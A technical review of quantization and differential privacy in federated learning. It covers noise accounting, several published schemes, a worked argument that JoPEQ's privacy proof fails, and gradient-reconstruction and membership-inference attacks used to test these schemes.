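Here E_Q is the average over uploads drawn from Q. A larger α gives more weight to uploads that are much likelier under P. For Gaussian noise the divergence is at most αs₂²/(2σ²), where s₂ is the ℓ₂ sensitivity, and the divergences of successive rounds add up. Guo and colleagues convert a total of r_α to the usual form with

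ε = r_α + ln((α − 1)/α) − (ln δ + ln α)/(α − 1).

The designer may use whichever α gives the smallest ε. With σ = 19.4 and a sensitivity of 2, one upload adds 0.0053α to the privacy loss bound, and a hundred add 0.53α. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the best α is about 5.3, which gives ε = 4.9 for the whole run. Applying basic composition to the classical per-upload figure would give ε = 50 and a δ a hundred times larger. In practice, the designer fixes the total ε and the maximum number of rounds a client may join, and solves for σ.

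### Does quantization harm privacy?

Two analyses of noise followed by quantization appear to reach opposite conclusions. In *Effects of Quantization on Federated Learning with Local Differential Privacy* (2022), Kim, Günlü and Schaefer have each client add Gaussian noise, then quantize and compress the result. They conclude that quantization saves bandwidth but "requires a larger perturbation" to meet the privacy guarantee. Kang and colleagues also add noise before quantizing, but conclude that fewer quantization levels give better privacy.

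According to Kang and colleagues, the earlier analysis replaced the real process with an approximation in which the rounding error enters before the Gaussian noise, so the error counts as part of the client's input and raises the sensitivity. In the one-number example with a step size of 0.25, stochastic rounding can move a number by up to 0.25 in either direction. If the client rounded before adding noise, two inputs could end up 2.5 apart instead of 2, and ε would be 1.25. But the client adds the noise first, which gives ε = 1, and by the post-processing rule, rounding afterward cannot increase ε. Kim and colleagues' extra noise does not weaken privacy, but the client does not need it to compensate for rounding error.

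Kang and colleagues also calculate how much rounding helps. They take one number x between −C/2 and C/2, add Gaussian noise, and stochastically round the result to one of k levels between −C and C. The probability of each level is the chance that the noisy number lands near it, weighted by the chance of then rounding to that level. The outermost levels also include all noisy numbers beyond the range. The divergence of order 1 between the output distributions for two inputs is largest when the inputs are C/2 and −C/2.

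With C = 1, σ = 1 and only two levels, the client sends the upper level with probability 0.666 when the input is 0.5 and 0.334 when it is −0.5. The order-1 divergence is 0.23, compared with 0.50 without rounding. The rounded number also satisfies pure differential privacy, with ε = ln(0.666/0.334) = 0.69, whereas unrounded Gaussian noise has no finite ε at δ = 0. The paper's general formula for pure ε gives a looser bound of 1.32.

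The paper proves only that this upper bound on ε rises with the number of levels, and the exact ε could behave differently. But when the coarser levels are a subset of the finer ones, a simpler argument shows that the coarser upload is at least as private. For example, a server that receives a number on nine evenly spaced levels can randomly round it to five of them, and the result has exactly the same distribution as a five-level client's upload. The same argument applies to whole updates.

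The paper's formulas cover only one number. Adding pure ε over a million weights would give a total too large to be useful, so for a whole update the designer must rely on the Gaussian noise and the post-processing rule. The noise must also be strong enough for the claimed ε. Kang and colleagues train with noise of variance 0.03 and state that this gives ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for a client's whole dataset. They clip each update to length 0.5, so the sensitivity is 1, and a single upload with this noise has ε of about 40. An ε of 5 for one upload would take a variance of about 0.8. The stated ε therefore cannot bound what a server learns from individual uploads, though the paper's argument about rounding does not depend on it.

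### Rounding before the noise

A client may need more noise if it quantizes its update before adding the noise. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.25 turns 0.374 into 0.25 and 0.376 into 0.5, so a gap of 0.002 becomes 0.25. Across a million weights, such jumps can move two nearly identical updates far apart.

In *D2P-Fed*, Wang, Jia and Song (2020) calculate how much rounding raises the sensitivity in a scheme that clips, rounds stochastically and then adds noise. For d weights and a clipping length of C, they use √d + 1 levels and show that the sensitivity rises from 2C to 4C, which doubles the noise. Their bound allows each number to move by at most half a step, but stochastic rounding can move it by nearly a whole step, which makes the sensitivity up to 6C if the levels run from −C to C. For a million weights, the scheme needs 1,001 levels, or about 10 bits per number. By their formula,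 using only two levels over the same range would raise the sensitivity about a thousandfold. They also rotate the update at random before rounding, which spreads it evenly over the weights and allows a narrower range.

Designers accept this drawback because noise on a grid has practical advantages. The client can draw it with exact integer arithmetic, and the sum stays on the grid, as secure aggregation requires. The discrete Gaussian gives each multiple x of the step size a probability proportional to exp(−x²/(2σ²)). Wang and colleagues show that its Rényi divergence has the same bound as ordinary Gaussian noise, so the same accounting across rounds applies. To keep uploads within a limited range, the client can cut off or wrap around large values after adding the noise without weakening the guarantee.

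*A Quantization-based Technique for Privacy Preserving Distributed Learning* (2024) describes an earlier scheme, cpSGD, which adds binomial noise to uniformly quantized gradients. The client flips m fair coins, counts the heads and subtracts m/2. With four coins the noise runs from −2 to 2, so level 3 can become 1 but level 4 cannot, and a server that receives 1 can rule out level 4. Wang and colleagues criticize binomial noise for this, but the probability falls from 1/16 with four coins to a negligible 2⁻¹⁰⁰ with a hundred. Their more important criticism is that the known privacy analysis for binomial noise composes loosely, so the stated ε grows quickly over many rounds. The analysis also depends on the largest change in any single weight, which a random rotation can increase.

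### A table of output probabilities

Chaudhuri, Guo and Rabbat (2022), in *Privacy-Aware Compression for Federated Data Analysis*, do not add noise to a level. They have a computer choose the probability of every output for every input. The client first rounds its number stochastically to an input grid, then uses private randomness to draw an output from the row of a table for that grid point. The server replaces each output with a value from a published list. The table has to satisfy three conditions:

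- For every output, the probabilities in any two rows differ by a factor of at most exp(ε).
- The average decoded value for each row equals the input.
- The total variance over all rows is as small as possible.

This is the minimum variance unbiased (MVU) mechanism. For one bit, inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, the client sends a 1 with probability 0.731 if the grid point is 1 and 0.269 if it is 0. The server decodes a 1 as 1.582 and a 0 as −0.582. A client that holds 0.37 sends a 1 with probability 0.440, so the decoded value averages 0.440 × 1.582 − 0.560 × 0.582 = 0.37. The variance is between 0.92 and 1.17, depending on the input, compared with 2 for Laplace noise with the same ε. For a single number, designing the noise and the rounding together can reduce the error as well as the number of bits.

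An update with many weights is harder to protect, because the ε of every weight adds to the total. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore allow the output probabilities to differ more when two inputs are further apart, and add up the privacy loss over changes that fit within the clipping length. But the initial rounding can lengthen the update, so the client has to repeat the rounding until the length is acceptable, which introduces a small bias.

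Guo and colleagues remove that first rounding step. For an input between two grid points, they interpolate the logarithms of the two rows' probabilities and rescale the resulting probabilities to add up to one. The method is no longer exactly unbiased, but it leaves the length of the input unchanged. With a two-point input grid, the Rényi divergence for a whole update is at most αMs²/2, where s is the largest distance between two scaled updates and M is the maximum Fisher information, which measures how quickly the output distribution changes with the input.

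A client that adds Gaussian noise and sends one sign bit per weight usually reports the ε of the unrounded numbers, even though the signs contain only 64% of their information. Guo and colleagues instead calculate ε from the bit the client sends. In their tests with ℓ₂ clipping, their one-bit method gave nearly the same accuracy as unrounded Gaussian noise at the same ε, while sending signs did slightly worse.

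### Random choice of level

A quantizer can also provide differential privacy without added noise if it chooses levels randomly and every input can produce every level. In *Randomized Quantization Is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, the client keeps a random subset of the levels, then rounds stochastically to one of the two nearest levels that remain. Suppose the levels are 0.25 apart and the client holds 0.37. Ordinary stochastic rounding gives 0.25 or 0.50, but if the client drops 0.50 and 0.75, it may send 1.00. A server that receives 1.00 therefore can't rule out 0.37. The outermost levels have to lie beyond the permitted inputs, and the client must not reveal which levels it kept.

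Nguyen and colleagues use only the two levels around each number. The client sends the nearer one with probability p = exp(ε₁)/(exp(ε₁) + 1) and the other with probability 1 − p. Their privacy constraint is

exp(−ε₁) ≤ p/(1 − p) ≤ exp(ε₁),

which, as noted earlier, covers only inputs in the same interval between levels. To see what happens elsewhere, take 2 bits over the range −1 to 1, so that the levels are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and set ε₁ = 1. An input of 0.1 gives 1/3 with probability 73% and −1/3 with probability 27%. For −0.1, the two probabilities are swapped, so the ratio is e and the guarantee holds. An input of 0.5 gives 1/3 or 1 and never −1/3. Comparing it with 0.1 requires δ to be at least 0.27. Inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 have no upload in common, which requires δ = 1.

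The stated guarantee therefore fails for inputs in different intervals, and lowering ε₁ does not fix this. At ε₁ = 10⁻⁶, which the paper uses in its training tests, the client in effect flips a fair coin between the two levels. Nearly all the server can learn from the upload is then which interval the number lies in, which the constraint does not cover. Limiting the guarantee to a change in a single training example does not help either, since even a small change can move a weight across an interval boundary. With one bit there is only one interval, so the mechanism satisfies ε₁-differential privacy for each weight. With more bits, a valid design needs a constraint on every pair of inputs, like the one in the MVU table.

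The same paper's comparison with Laplace noise is also uneven. For inputs between −10 and 10, the Laplace baseline has to hide a difference of 20, while the 6-bit quantizer hides only differences within one interval, which is 0.32 wide. At ε₁ = 0.1, the formulas give a noise variance of 80,000 for the baseline and an average squared error of about 0.03 for the quantizer. Laplace noise that hid only a difference of 0.32 would have a variance of about 20.

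The paper correctly converts its per-weight ε to a value for a whole upload. Its test network has 159,010 weights, so ε₁ = 10⁻⁶ per weight gives ε = 0.16 for one upload. This total is valid only if the guarantee for each weight holds.

### Errors that void the guarantee

A scale factor such as QSGD's norm voids the privacy guarantee if the client computes it before adding noise, however noisy the levels are. The norm is also informative, since unusual data tends to produce large gradients. Adding noise to the norm uses part of the privacy budget and achieves little. For a norm between 0 and 1, for example, Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 has a scale of 10.

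The client can instead compute the scale from the noisy update. With a million weights and σ = 19.4, the noisy vector is about 19,400 long, give or take 14, and the client's update changes the expected length by less than 0.0001. The scale is so predictable that the client may as well fix it in advance. The client may also send other information, such as the positions of the largest weights or the number of training examples, which federated averaging uses to weight each client. The designer has to treat this information as public, fix it in advance or protect it with noise.

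Some compression schemes use error feedback, which stores what one upload left out and adds it to the next. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that this is incompatible with differential privacy. Suppose a client holds 0.37, adds noise of −1.20 and uploads −0.83. It stores the difference, 1.20. If its next number is 0.10, it uploads 1.30 plus fresh noise. When the server adds the two uploads, the first noise cancels out, leaving 0.47 plus the fresh noise. Clipping after adding the stored difference would restore the privacy guarantee, but the clipped value would be almost entirely old noise.

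**Floating-point noise.** The proofs assume that noise can take any real value, but a computer can produce only finitely many. Suppose a crude generator makes only multiples of 0.1. A client with 0.37 may upload 0.47 or 1.27, and one with 0.42 may upload 0.52 or 1.32, but the two can never upload the same value, so the server can tell them apart. Ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit generators have much finer gaps, but the last digits of an upload can still rule out some inputs. Rounding the upload to a coarse, fixed grid with a limited range removes those digits, provided the client computes the noise precisely enough that each level has very nearly the right probability. Discrete noise drawn with exact integer arithmetic also avoids the problem.

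A weak random number generator can let the server remove the noise. The update is so small beside the noise that each unrounded upload is close to the noise itself. If a weight is about 0.001 and σ is 19.4, the server learns roughly the first 14 binary digits of each draw. The Mersenne Twister, a common general-purpose generator, has an internal state of 19,937 bits, and its outputs are linear functions of that state. A few thousand noisy numbers could be enough for the server to work out the state, regenerate the noise for the whole update and subtract it. A cryptographically secure generator prevents this because computing its state from its outputs is infeasible in practice.

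**Reused noise.** If a client adds the same noise z in two rounds, uploading 0.37 + z and then 0.12 + z, the server can subtract one upload from the other and learn that the two values differ by exactly 0.25. Noise can repeat when software restarts from a saved state or when many devices ship with the same seed. Wang and colleagues reuse noise deliberately. In their protocol, the clients in a round share a seed, generate the same noise and each add an equal fraction of it. The server must therefore see only the sum, since subtracting one client's upload from another's would cancel the noise. Any participating client can also regenerate the full noise and subtract it from the published total, so the scheme gives no protection against a server that colludes with even one client.

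## Counting rounding error as part of the noise

Adding full-strength noise to an update and then rounding it gives a valid privacy guarantee, but both steps add error to the average, and normally only the noise counts towards ε. If the rounding error could replace some of the noise, the model would be more accurate for the same ε.

If a weight lies between −1 and 1 and the designer wants ε = 4, Laplace noise has a scale of 0.5 and a variance of 0.50. One-bit dithered quantization with a range from −2.25 to 2.25 has a step size of 2.25, and its rounding error has a variance of 0.42. Adding the full Laplace noise to the rounding error gives a total variance of 0.92. If the rounding error could supply 0.42 of the required 0.50, the total would fall to 0.50, a reduction of 46%. The possible reduction shrinks quickly with finer steps. At 4 bits over the same range, the rounding error has a variance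 below 0.007, so counting it would reduce the total by only about 1%.

Lang and colleagues designed a scheme called JoPEQ (joint privacy enhancement and quantization) to get this saving even when clients do not trust the server. Its privacy proof fails because the local noise it requires does not exist.

### How JoPEQ works

JoPEQ adds local noise to subtractive dithered quantization:

1. The client multiplies its update h by a scale factor ζ = √M/(3‖h‖), where M is the number of blocks that the quantizer rounds separately. If each block is a single weight, the scaled weights have a root-mean-square size of 1/3.
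2. It generates a dither for each block from the seed it shares with the server.
3. It draws local noise from a private seed.
4. It adds the dither and the noise to the scaled update, rounds the sum, and sends the resulting levels together with ζ.
5. The server regenerates the dither, subtracts it and divides by ζ.

For example, the update (0.02, −0.04, 0.04, 0) has length 0.06, so ζ is 2/(3 × 0.06) = 11.1, and multiplying by ζ turns the third weight into 0.44. With one bit and a step size of 2.25, the two levels are −1.125 and 1.125. Adding local noise of 0.20 and dither of −0.90 to the scaled weight gives −0.26, so the client sends the lower level. The server subtracts the dither to get −0.225 and divides by 11.1, which gives −0.02 instead of 0.04. Errors this large are normal at one bit per weight, and training relies on averaging over many clients and rounds to reduce them.

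When a block contains several weights, the quantizer rounds it to the nearest point of a lattice, a regular grid in several dimensions. In two dimensions, for instance, a hexagonal grid gives a smaller average error than rounding each weight separately at the same bit rate.

The local noise has to turn the uniform rounding error into Laplace noise. Lang and colleagues specify it by its characteristic function, which for a random number X is Φ(t), the average of exp(itX). If X is symmetric around zero, this is simply the average of cos(tX). When two independent random numbers are added, their characteristic functions multiply. The required function for the local noise is therefore the one for Laplace noise divided by the one for the rounding error. For single weights, this is

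Φₙ(t) = [1 / (1 + (2t/ε)²)] ÷ [sin(tΔ/2) / (tΔ/2)].

The first bracket corresponds to Laplace noise of scale 2/ε, and the second to uniform error over a step of size Δ. For blocks of several weights, the paper also gives a version whose target is a multivariate t-distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails.

### Reported accuracy

Lang and colleagues compared JoPEQ with adding noise and quantizing separately. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ten clients trained three models, with each weight rounded separately. The final test accuracies were:

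| Method | Linear model | Two hidden layers | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise or quantization | 84% | 75% | 79% |
| Quantization only | 84% | 76% | 84% |
| Laplace noise only | 85% | 70% | 77% |
| Laplace noise, then quantization | 78% | 55% | 75% |
| JoPEQ | 84% | 70% | 79% |

The paper also plots the linear model's accuracy during training at one bit and ε = 4. JoPEQ nearly matched the methods that used only noise or only quantization, and did better than the MVU mechanism, whose output probabilities are computed numerically. MVU has a valid guarantee for each weight, so this comparison does not show that JoPEQ is more accurate at equal privacy.

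The accuracies are low for MNIST, where small convolutional networks usually exceed 98%. Quantization alone raised the convolutional network's accuracy by five points. Lang and colleagues suggest that a little noise can help training. Differences of a few points in this table may therefore have little to do with the privacy method.

On CIFAR-10, 30 clients trained a convolutional network with about 170,000 weights, rounding them in pairs and using the t-distribution. JoPEQ's advantage over the separate method was smaller:

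| Method | 2 bits, ε = 2 | 2 bits, ε = 3 | 1 bit, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise or quantization | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Quantization only | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| t-distributed noise only | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| t-distributed noise, then quantization | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| JoPEQ | 68% | 71% | 70% |

The reported signal-to-noise ratios suggest that JoPEQ's total error did not follow the intended t-distribution. If it had, JoPEQ's ratio would equal that of t-distributed noise alone. At 2 bits and ε = 2, the ratio was −21.3 decibels with JoPEQ and −23.5 with the noise alone, so JoPEQ's error had about 40% less power. Noise followed by quantization also had less error than noise alone (−21.8 decibels), although an independent rounding error can only add to the total. The quantizer probably cut off the largest noise values, though a heavy-tailed distribution can also give erratic averages. Cutting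 off noisy values does not weaken privacy when the noise already provides the whole guarantee, but JoPEQ's guarantee depends on the exact distribution of the total error, which the cut-off changes.

### Why the required noise does not exist

The formula for the local noise divides by zero at some values of t, such as t = 2π/Δ. At that value, as the rounding error e runs from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, te runs from −π to π, which is one full period of the cosine. The positive and negative parts cancel, so the average of cos(te) is zero.

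Adding independent local noise multiplies this zero by Φₙ(t), which is at most 1 in size, so the product is still zero. But the characteristic function of Laplace noise, 1/(1 + (2t/ε)²), is positive at every t. With ε = 4 and Δ = 2.25, it is 0.34 at the point where the sum's characteristic function must be zero. Therefore, no independent noise can make the total error exactly Laplace, whatever the step size.

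The formula fails before t reaches the zero. In the same example, the zero is at t = 2.79, but at t = 2.5 the formula gives Φₙ = 3.4, a value no probability distribution can have.

The same conclusion follows without characteristic functions. When the total error is divided by the step size, the remainder is uniform whatever independent noise the client adds, because the rounding error is uniform over exactly one step. The remainder of a Laplace error would not be uniform. With a scale of 0.5 and a step size of 2.25, remainders near zero would be almost five times as common as remainders near half a step.

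The objection also applies to the t-distribution and to Gaussian noise, because their characteristic functions are never zero. Rounding to a lattice does not avoid it, because the characteristic function of the uniform error over a lattice cell also has zeros.

With a very small step size, the first zero moves to a high frequency, where the Laplace value is already close to zero. Suitable local noise can then bring the total very close to a Laplace distribution. But the rounding error is so small that counting it barely reduces the local noise needed. The reduction is large only with coarse steps, where the mismatch with the Laplace distribution is also large.

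Lang and colleagues do not say how the client should draw noise from their formula. The formula does not describe a probability distribution, so the published code they used for their experiments must draw from some other distribution. The privacy of those experiments depends on that distribution. Anyone who wants to rely on the reported accuracies would first need to find the sampling routine and calculate ε for the noise it actually draws.

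### Can coarse rounding replace the noise?

Another theorem in the paper states that sufficiently coarse rounding provides the guarantee almost alone, with local noise of "infinitesimally small variance". For a quantizer with range γ and R bits per weight, the condition is

√24 ≤ γε/2^R.

The proof compares variances. Laplace noise of scale 2/ε has variance 8/ε², and uniform error over a step of size Δ = 2γ/2^R has variance Δ²/12. The condition is that the variance of the uniform error is at least as large as that of the Laplace noise.

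A large variance does not guarantee privacy, because differential privacy limits how much more likely each upload is under one input than under another. With γ = 10, one bit and ε = 1, the condition holds, since 10 × 1/2 = 5 is more than √24, or about 4.90. The step size is then 10. Without local noise, dithered quantization lets the server tell two inputs apart with certainty in a share of cases equal to their distance divided by the step size. For inputs of −1 and 1, that share is 2/10, or 20%. Pure differential privacy allows no such cases. Adding local noise of tiny variance would flip the level too rarely to bring the ratio of probabilities down to e, the limit when ε = 1.

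The problem gets worse as ε grows, because the theorem then permits a smaller step. At the smallest permitted step, the server can tell −1 from 1 with certainty in a fraction ε/√24 of cases. This is 41% at ε = 2, 82% at ε = 4, and 100% once ε reaches 4.9.

The theorem also contradicts the formula for the local noise. In the example, the rounding error has a variance of 8.33, while the Laplace noise it should help produce has a variance of only 8, so the local noise would need a variance of −0.33. If the two variances were equal, the local noise would have to be constant, and the total error would be uniform instead of Laplace.

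### What ε covers in JoPEQ

Even if the total error had exactly the intended Laplace distribution, the stated ε would apply to one weight, not to a client's whole update. Lang and colleagues nevertheless claim ε-local differential privacy with respect to the client's dataset in each round.

The linear MNIST model maps 28 × 28 pixels to 10 output scores, so it has 7,840 weights and 10 biases, or 7,850 parameters. JoPEQ scales every update to a length of √7,850/3, or about 29.5. Two opposite updates whose scaled entries are all 1/3 or −1/3 differ by 2/3 in each entry. With Laplace noise of scale 0.5, each entry can contribute (2/3)/0.5 = 1.33 to ε, so the exact ε for the whole update is about 10,500, not 4.

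A typical upload would be enough for the server to distinguish these updates. They are 59 units apart, which is more than 80 times the standard deviation of the noise along the line between them (0.71). To reach ε = 4 for the whole update, the client would have to raise the Laplace scale from 0.5 to about 1,300. The accuracy results don't show how a model would perform with that much noise.

The scaling causes other problems:

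- **The scale factor has no noise.** Like QSGD's norm, ζ gives the server the exact length of the update, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge.
- **The scaling does not limit individual weights.** The proof assumes that every scaled block has a length of at most 1, but up to a ninth of the blocks can be longer. If a single weight accounts for the whole update of the linear model, its scaled value is 29.5.
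- **The t-distribution proof uses too small a sensitivity.** It states that two points in the unit ball are at most √2 apart, but opposite points are 2 apart.

The paper suggests replacing the scaling with a fixed truncation of the update, which would reduce accuracy somewhat. Clipping the update to a public length would remove the first two problems, but the designer would still have to calculate the noise for the whole update.

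### What remains valid

Dithered quantization is still safe, by the post-processing rule, if the client first adds enough local noise for the intended ε. The MNIST comparison tested this method by adding Laplace noise and then quantizing. A designer should therefore compare other schemes with its accuracies of 78%, 55% and 75%, not with JoPEQ's 84%, 70% and 79%. Even these accuracies were obtained with an ε for each weight and a scale factor sent without noise.

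If a client adds weaker local noise, the designer can calculate the guarantee from that noise alone. In the one-bit example with ε = 4, JoPEQ's method leaves a variance of 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08 for the local noise. Ordinary Laplace noise with this variance would have a scale of about 0.20 and give an ε of about 10 for each weight.

The convergence results do not depend on the faulty privacy proof. For smooth and strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped functions with a single minimum), Lang and colleagues prove that the gap to the best model shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. They also show that with K equally weighted clients, the mean squared error that JoPEQ adds to the global model falls as 1/K. These proofs require the total error to have zero mean and a known variance, but it does not have to be Laplace. They therefore also cover full-strength noise followed by dithered quantization,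 with the larger combined variance of the two errors, provided the quantizer's range is wide enough for the noisy values.

### Criticism and later work

Shahmiri and colleagues criticized JoPEQ in 2023 because, with almost no local noise, it relies on randomness that the server can regenerate. They also noted that its privacy analysis covers only the decoded value, while the server sees the message and the dither. The second objection matters little for JoPEQ, because with a fixed step size the decoded value already reveals both. If JoPEQ's total error really were Laplace, its privacy guarantee would hold against the server too.

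Ling and colleagues, who developed the CEPAM scheme for trusted servers, made a narrower criticism. They wrote that JoPEQ's designers "do not specify how to design the requisite infinitesimal noise" for a Gaussian total, and called the task highly non-trivial. The 2026 follow-up, *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism*, repeats the criticism. It is too mild, since no independent noise can make the total Gaussian at a fixed step size, and slightly unfair, since Lang and colleagues had left Gaussian noise to future work. Ling and colleagues also accepted the Laplace and t-distribution guarantees, which fail for the same reason.

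Other researchers have cited JoPEQ's guarantee without questioning it. For example, *Compression with Exact Error Distribution for Federated Learning* lists JoPEQ among methods that achieve differential privacy through a precise noise distribution.

Two of JoPEQ's designers, Natalie Lang and Nir Shlezinger, later took a safer approach in *Compressed Private Aggregation for Scalable and Robust Federated Learning over Massive Networks*. The client compresses its update into a few bits and then applies randomized response, the coin-flipping method, to them. The paper attributes its differential privacy guarantee solely to this last step. It cites JoPEQ as a way to get extra privacy from quantization, but leaves this to future work. *OLALa* (Lang, Simhi and Shlezinger, 2025), a more recent paper on adaptive quantizers, describes dithered quantization only as "potentially enhancing privacy preservation".

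### A local noise that fits the quantizer

No local noise can produce an exact Laplace total at a fixed step size, but Shahmiri and colleagues show that a client can closely approximate the Laplace curve with straight lines. The client adds a random whole number of steps and a uniform offset within one step, both drawn from its own randomness. Dithered rounding then adds a second uniform error of the same width. The two uniform errors sum to a triangular distribution, and the overlapping triangles for different numbers of steps form a density made of straight lines between grid points.

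For a weight between −1 and 1 with ε = 1, the designer can use a step size of 2. The client adds no steps with probability 46%, and one step up or down with probability 17% each. Each further step is less likely by a factor of e. The total error has a variance of 8.03, compared with 8.33 for Laplace noise followed by the same quantizer.

This small saving comes from replacing Laplace noise with a slightly more efficient local noise, not from counting the rounding error. The new noise has a variance of 7.70 and gives ε = 1 without any rounding, because moving the input by up to 2 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e.

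The rounding error helps hide small differences. If two inputs are only 0.1 apart, the local noise alone still allows a worst-case ratio of e, so ε is 1. Dithered quantization lowers ε to 0.08. This matters for whole updates, where the difference between two datasets may be spread thinly over many weights and the designer limits only the sum of the absolute differences.

Ordinary Laplace noise protects a whole update from the server with less error than this joint design. By the formula of Shahmiri and colleagues, the straight-line noise in this example has an ε of 0.86 per unit of difference. Laplace noise with the same ε, followed by the same quantizer, has a total variance of 3.0, compared with 8.03 for the joint design.

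Shahmiri and colleagues compared their full scheme, which mixes random step sizes so that the total noise is exactly Laplace, with MVU on numbers between −1 and 1, using 5 bits per number on average. When both schemes were set for low error, theirs gave better privacy against people who saw only the decoded values, but MVU gave better privacy against the server. They recommend their scheme when protection from those people matters more than protection from the server.

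## Testing quantization and noise together

A privacy proof can contain a mistake, as JoPEQ's does, and even a correct proof does not cover errors in the code. Testers can look for both kinds of error by attacking the uploads that clients actually send. JoPEQ and two other schemes that combine quantization with randomness appeared to protect clients well in privacy tests, but two of the tests used weak attacks and the third did not attack individual uploads. Stronger attacks have recovered images from updates with similar amounts of noise.

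### JoPEQ against iDLG

Lang and colleagues attacked JoPEQ with iDLG, an early form of gradient matching. They used a single client training LeNet on CIFAR-10 and supplied the true label to make the attack easier. On raw gradients, the attack reproduced the example images perfectly. Its average SSIM over 70 images fell during 30 epochs of training, which the researchers attributed to sparser gradients. With JoPEQ at ε = 3 and 8 bits, SSIM was close to zero from the start. Quantization alone at 8 bits only partly damaged the images, while Laplace noise alone stopped the attack even at ε = 10.

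At 8 bits, nearly all of JoPEQ's protection must come from the local noise. If the researchers set the quantizer's range as in their accuracy tests, the step size at ε = 3 was about 0.13 and the rounding error had a variance of 0.0014, compared with 0.89 for the intended total error. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about JoPEQ's main claim, that rounding error can replace part of the noise. It shows only that the noise drawn by the published code, whatever its distribution, was enough to stop iDLG.

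Lang and colleagues also plotted the reconstruction error at several bit rates. With strong noise, JoPEQ and plain Laplace noise both raised the error to its maximum. With weak noise, JoPEQ's error was higher than that of Laplace noise, and at 4 bits it levelled off instead of falling as ε grew. They took this as a sign that rounding alone was protecting the data.

A better attack would probably lower that 4-bit curve. The step size there is about 1, so the server knows that each scaled weight lies within about 0.5 of its decoded value, but iDLG does not use this fact. Suppose a wrong image gives gradients that differ from the true ones by an average of 0.01 per weight after scaling. Over LeNet's 15,000 or so weights, these differences total 150 steps. By the formula for dithered quantization, the chance that the wrong image is consistent with every decoded value is at most exp(−150). The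 server could therefore reject nearly every wrong image, though it would still have to find the right one.

### Private rounding against DLG

Nguyen and colleagues tested their private rounding against DLG, the original gradient-matching attack. The client trained LeNet on one MNIST digit for one step and uploaded 6 bits per weight. The researchers compared ordinary stochastic rounding with private rounding at ε₁ = 10⁻⁶ per weight. The table gives SSIM after 40 DLG iterations.

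| Digit | Ordinary stochastic rounding | Private rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.127 | 0.012 |

With private rounding, the results were no better than the random images the attack started from, which scored 0.005 to 0.023.

Most gradient entries for a single digit are close to zero, so many of them probably fell in the same interval between levels. For those entries, the random rounding between levels hides everything, so any attack would fail. The privacy proof does not cover entries in different intervals, and DLG is a poor test of them because it tries to match the randomly rounded values as if they were real gradient values.

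The paper's training results show that the uploads reveal far more than the stated ε allows. If the total of ε = 0.16 per upload held for any two updates, one upload could carry at most ε · tanh(ε/2) nats of information about the client's data, or 0.018 bits. Training took 20 rounds with 10 clients each, so all 200 uploads together could carry less than 4 bits, about enough to pick the best of 16 random networks. Yet the full version of the scheme reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST. The model must have learned from the intervals, which a curious server also sees. The same check works on any paper that reports high accuracy at a tiny ε, and it doesn't require an attack.

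### Membership inference on the trained model

Kang and colleagues used membership inference to test Gaussian noise followed by stochastic rounding. A hundred clients trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 rounds, with a noise variance of 0.03 in the main test. The attacker trained 64 shadow models on 20,000 images each. It then checked whether the real model's error on each target image was unusually low for a model trained without that image.

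The attack was less accurate on every quantized model than on the unquantized one, and its accuracy generally fell as the number of quantization levels decreased. More noise also weakened the attack. These results fit the paper's theory, but they are only weak evidence about what a curious server can learn, because the attacker saw none of the individual uploads. It saw only the final global model, which combines uploads from many clients over 150 rounds.

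Lower accuracy could also explain the trend. With fewer levels, the trained model classified images less accurately, and a model that fits its training data less closely is usually less vulnerable to membership attacks, however the uploads were protected. To separate the two effects, a tester could add more noise to the unquantized scheme until both models are equally accurate, then compare how much they leak.

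### Stronger attacks on noisy updates

Yue and colleagues tested their attack, which searches over small images and then cleans up the result, on updates from clients using FedCDP. This defence clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to it. The researchers measured the noise by the signal-to-noise ratio. At 0 decibels the noise has as much power as the clipped gradient, and at −20 decibels it has a hundred times as much.

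At 0 decibels, the attack recovered most of the structure of the photos. The recovered images got gradually worse as the noise increased, but some structure was still visible at −20 decibels, by which point the trained model had lost much of its accuracy. The attack also defeated Soteria and PRECODE, two defences that alter the network's internal features and had held up against older attacks.

These results make iDLG's failures against Laplace noise and JoPEQ look less reassuring. JoPEQ scales the weights to a typical size of 1/3, so Laplace noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 decibel at ε = 10 and about −9 decibels at ε = 3. Yue and colleagues recovered visible structure at similar ratios, although from different images and with a different training set-up. Inverting Gradients failed in their setting even on unprotected updates.

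*Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. After each step, the attack computes the gradient that the current picture would produce and adjusts the picture to bring this gradient closer to the uploaded one. The generator was trained only on faces, but with noise-free gradients the attack also recovered other kinds of photos.

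The researchers tested noisy gradients on 256 by 256 pixel photos of faces, with one photo per update and a small convolutional network:

| Noise variance | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 dB | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 28.0 dB | 4% |
| 0.001 | 24.1 dB | 6% |
| 0.01 | 15.0 dB | 19% |
| 0.1 | 9.0 dB | 35% |

With Gaussian noise of variance 0.01, seven earlier attacks scored between 6.6 and 13.9 decibels. A plain grey image of the right average brightness scores 12 decibels if the photo's pixels have a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range. Most of the earlier attacks were therefore close to or below what a server could score without the upload, and the new one was only slightly above it. Laplace noise of the same variance gave almost the same results.

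The scores on noisy gradients somewhat overstate the attack's success. During the attack, the reconstruction first gets closer to the true photo, then moves away as it starts to fit the noise. Meng and colleagues reported the score at the closest point, which a real attacker could not identify without the photo. They also added noise without clipping the gradients, so the noise has no ε. The attack reached only 10.8 decibels on ResNet-18 even without noise, so that network would be a poor choice for testing a defence against it.

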